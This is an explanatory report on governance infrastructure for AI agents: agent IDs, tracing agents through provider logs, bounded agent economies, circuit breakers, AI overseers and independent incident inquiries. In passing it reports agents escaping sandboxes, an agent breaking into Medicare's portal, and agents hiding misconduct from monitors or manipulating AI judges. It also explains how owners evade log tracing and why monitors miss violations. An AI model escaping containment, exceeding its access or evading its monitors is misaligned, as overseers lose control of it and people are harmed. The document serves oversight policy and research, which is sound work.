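Most safety work tries to change the agents themselves, for example through training. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that agents also need shared systems around them, much as safe roads need traffic lights and number plates as well as trained drivers. One such system would give an ID to each running copy of an agent, because two copies of one model can have different owners and tools. Only a unique identifier is essential, but the record could hold more. For one of the agents that repeated the false claim about bicycle helmets, it might look like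 this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that belongs to this running copy alone |
| Owner | A verified name, which an intermediary holds and discloses only for good reason, such as a lawsuit |
| Origin | The agent that created this one, if any |
| Tools | Can search the web and send messages, but cannot spend money |
| Human oversight | The owner approves every purchase |
| Certificate | An auditor's confirmation of the two entries above, with an expiry date |

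If the agents also kept logs that referred to these IDs, the helmet maker could trace the claim from agent to agent and ask a court for the owners' names. It would still have to prove who caused its loss. On Moltbook, such IDs would have shown immediately how few people were behind the registered agents, but not who had decided on a post's content. They would have helped Hugging Face little, because an intruder with stolen credentials has no reason to show its own ID.

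*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents that carry no ID. Most capable agents run on a model hosted by a company that logs the text it receives and the customer's account. An investigator can put a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it, then ask the company to search its logs from those few minutes for the string. In tests, this almost always worked when the owner wasn't trying to hide. An owner can evade the search by rewording everything before it reaches the model, so the paper also tests signals that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, and reports that these survived rewording. The method doesn't work on agents whose owners run the model on their own computers.

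Hugging Face could have left such a string in files the intruder was likely to open, then asked several companies to search their logs for it. OpenAI would have had to search logs from its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts, but the search might still have identified the source sooner. The logs could also help show who was behind a Moltbook post, since the text an agent sends to its model probably includes its owner's instructions. The investigator would then be reading private instructions, so someone would have to decide which posts justify that.

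Simpler forms of identification are already in use. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different developers exchange messages. More than 100 technology companies had announced support by June 2025. Each agent has an agent card, a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. But the agent's operator writes the card, so the card doesn't prove who the operator is or that the description is true.

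Payment companies have gone further. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. Agent Pay lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf, but it covers only agents that pay by card.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It published a concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, said that more people favoured adapting existing standards than designing new ones (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). On 27 October NIST published ten principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Every agent should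 have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, along with minimal and temporary permissions and a log it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and its demonstrations are still to come (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). An official told PYMNTS that the US government does not yet have a unified way to identify agents across its own agencies (*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

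One objection to IDs is that they threaten privacy, because an ID that follows an agent across many services also creates a record of the agent's owner. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people or discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records could help attackers choose targets. Having an intermediary hold the owners' names reduces the risk but creates a single place to attack.

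Attackers can also forge IDs. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge the digital tokens that let users into government email accounts, and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Stolen IDs are hard to cancel without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to warn everyone who might accept them.

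Another problem is who controls the IDs. A single issuer could shut a business out of every market that requires an ID. If there are many issuers, some may check very little. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Reid and colleagues would like a service similar to Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, but nobody has set one up for agents.

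### Bounded economies and market rules

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define a sandbox economy as a set of markets where agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to form by accident as companies let agents buy and sell wherever people do. A crash in the agents' markets could then spread to the human economy.

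One proposal is to deliberately limit how much agent markets interact with the human economy. Agents might use their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, so that a collapse in the agent market would do less damage outside it. Giving every user the same amount of this currency would stop richer users from outbidding others, though a more capable agent might still spend its share better.

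*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds more detailed rules. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and people would check agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. A central directory would record every agent's owner, which again raises the objection about central control. Before a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently.

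Agents would also pay for activity that burdens others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the information was already there, and a low fee if it was new and verifiable.

Charges work well against nuisances that depend on an action being free. If holding a restaurant table costs 50 cents, someone who holds two to choose between pays $1, but the owner of an assistant that holds one at each of 400 restaurants pays $200. A fee for duplicates might also have discouraged whoever flooded Moltbook with identical cryptocurrency messages. The same fee would be unfair at curl, where several people may privately report the same flaw without knowing about one another. Charging pricing agents for each price change could even do harm, because undercutting would be less profitable, which could help sellers keep prices high.

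Reputation systems reward good conduct by showing an agent's record to those who might deal with it. They depend on IDs, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and one owner's agents can praise each other. Language models also tend to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising what others say. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use addresses both problems.

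A sandboxed agent economy is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection that allows this is also a possible way out. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the leakage problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through the service that let them install software.

A single company can't make the agent economy less permeable to the human economy, since owners can take their agents to a less strict marketplace. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful owners may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for a certified agent. Schemes such as Agent Pay connect agents directly to ordinary money, which makes a permeable economy more likely.

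### Circuit breakers for agents

A stock exchange can halt trading when the price moves too far, but many groups of agents have no price to watch. Tomašev and colleagues suggest instead measuring sudden increases in transactions between agents, the share of resources one group controls, or how quickly agents create new tools. They would respond in steps, from higher charges or speed limits for the busiest agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

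The right quantity to monitor depends on the harm. Message volume would have been a poor choice for OpenAI's message board, because agents posted fewer than seven messages a minute in the first three hours, which could easily go unnoticed on a service used by thousands of agents. A better choice would have been the number of agents reading something another agent had written. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, so this number should have been zero, and anything above zero could have stopped the run automatically. An automatic halt would also have overruled the staff who noticed the messages on 27 June and let the run continue. A company whose agents are meant to cooperate has no such obvious limit.

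Pricing agents that keep prices high would not trip a circuit breaker that detects sudden changes, because their prices are stable. The false claim about helmets might not trip one either if it spread through several platforms and each recorded only part of the increase.

A company can set limits for its own agents, and a marketplace can set them for its members. The marketplace also has to enforce its limits, which Moltbook failed to do for some accounts. Nobody can order a halt across the open internet. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who triggered a halt might not be legally protected from claims by the people it interrupted. They also recommend keeping some limits secret so that agents can't stay just below them. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a limit is fair.

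False alarms can make a circuit breaker cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a platform checks its traffic every minute, and one ordinary minute in a thousand trips the breaker. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the breaker will raise about 526 false alarms. If it also catches two real cascades a year, one halt in 264 is justified. If each halt costs users $1,000 in lost work, the breaker is worth having only if stopping a cascade saves more than about $264,000.

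If the platform raises the limit until only one ordinary minute in 100,000 trips it, there will be about five false alarms a year, and stopping a cascade will need to save only about $3,600 to justify the breaker. But the breaker may then react too late or miss a cascade.

These figures depend on knowing what ordinary activity looks like. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an agent economy, includes an alert for reviewers who approve 20 cases in a row. If honest reviewers approve 85% of cases, the chance that 20 decisions in a row are all approvals is 0.85^20, or 3.9%. The chance rises to 12% if they approve 90% of cases, and to 36% if they approve 95%. *AgentCity* therefore recommends basing such limits on observed behaviour, and giving a warning and investigating before freezing anyone.

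Tests of alarms on single agents have run into the same difficulty. *CURA* (2026) tested alarms for agents that operate a computer. With false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, stopping at the alarm saved 27% of the agents' steps. The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks. Using the same threshold in a new setting tripled the false-alarm rate. *RESCUE* (2026) studied alarms for AI models that control robots. An alarm designed for a 5% false-alarm rate exceeded that rate in practice, and in the main tests it went off so often that stopping the robot was not worthwhile.

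### Automated overseers

Counting messages is not enough to learn what they mean, so a person or a system also has to judge what agents are doing. Chan and colleagues propose oversight layers, which combine a monitor that flags an agent's actions with a way to reject them. A person could make each decision, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Fisher's NIST post *Back to the Future* (2026) warns about this, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. The post describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance. Such a plan would have suited the agent researching medical spending, because it is unlikely to have included breaking into Medicare's portal. A plan for ExploitGym would be harder to write, because hacking was the task.

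*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that AI judges decide whether an agent has completed its work, and that an AI overseer decide whether it should lose its bond. Independent bodies would provide the judges and test them strictly, because agents may try to manipulate them.

Overseers can share one another's faults as well as those of the agents they watch. Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1%. If the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the share that both miss is

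0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With a ρ of 0.8, this is 8.2%, so the second overseer catches very little that the first one missed. The forecasting study found a correlation close to 0.8 between models from different developers, although that correlation may not carry over to oversight. Having overseers discuss a case may not help either. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

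If developers train an agent to stop setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. *CURA* repeats the advice never to train an agent against its own monitor, and notes that its results come from agents that were not trying to evade the monitor.

Automated overseers can still be useful, and OpenAI's might well have caught the July agents if the company had run them on those tests. A company can also plant known violations among ordinary records and count how many its overseer finds, though this would not show how well the overseer handles violations that nobody thought to plant.

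### Independent investigators

METR wants AI companies to log every serious incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It made the proposal soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. The inquiry that followed in August gave outsiders much less access than METR had asked for:

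| What METR wants investigators to be able to do | What the August 2026 inquiry allowed |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the board's activity up to 13 July |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the inquiry's scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | Outside the inquiry's scope |

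OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and even its own researchers could not use it. Guaranteed access would therefore need to come with a duty to preserve models as evidence.

Critics objected that OpenAI controlled the inquiry's scope, the redactions and any future invitation, and some said such an inquiry should not be called independent. One critic wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested a law requiring companies to cooperate after serious incidents.

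The criticism of the terms is fair, but without the inquiry the public would have had only the company's account. A right of access would have mattered most for the days after 13 July, which no outsider examined.

A standing body would need to choose which incidents to investigate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. At one month each, investigating all 44 would take one team nearly four years. METR suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

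Such a body would also work best when one company holds the evidence. For Moltbook, or for the helmet case with its 400 owners, it would need the power to demand records from many people, most of whom had done nothing wrong. It would also have to learn that an incident had happened, and in the Medicare breach, discovery took 83 days.

NIST plans voluntary principles for handling cases where highly capable agents act outside their task during training and testing, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency also plans a group for organisations that develop and test such agents to discuss monitoring and containment. Voluntary principles could improve how companies investigate themselves, but they would not give outsiders a right to see the evidence.
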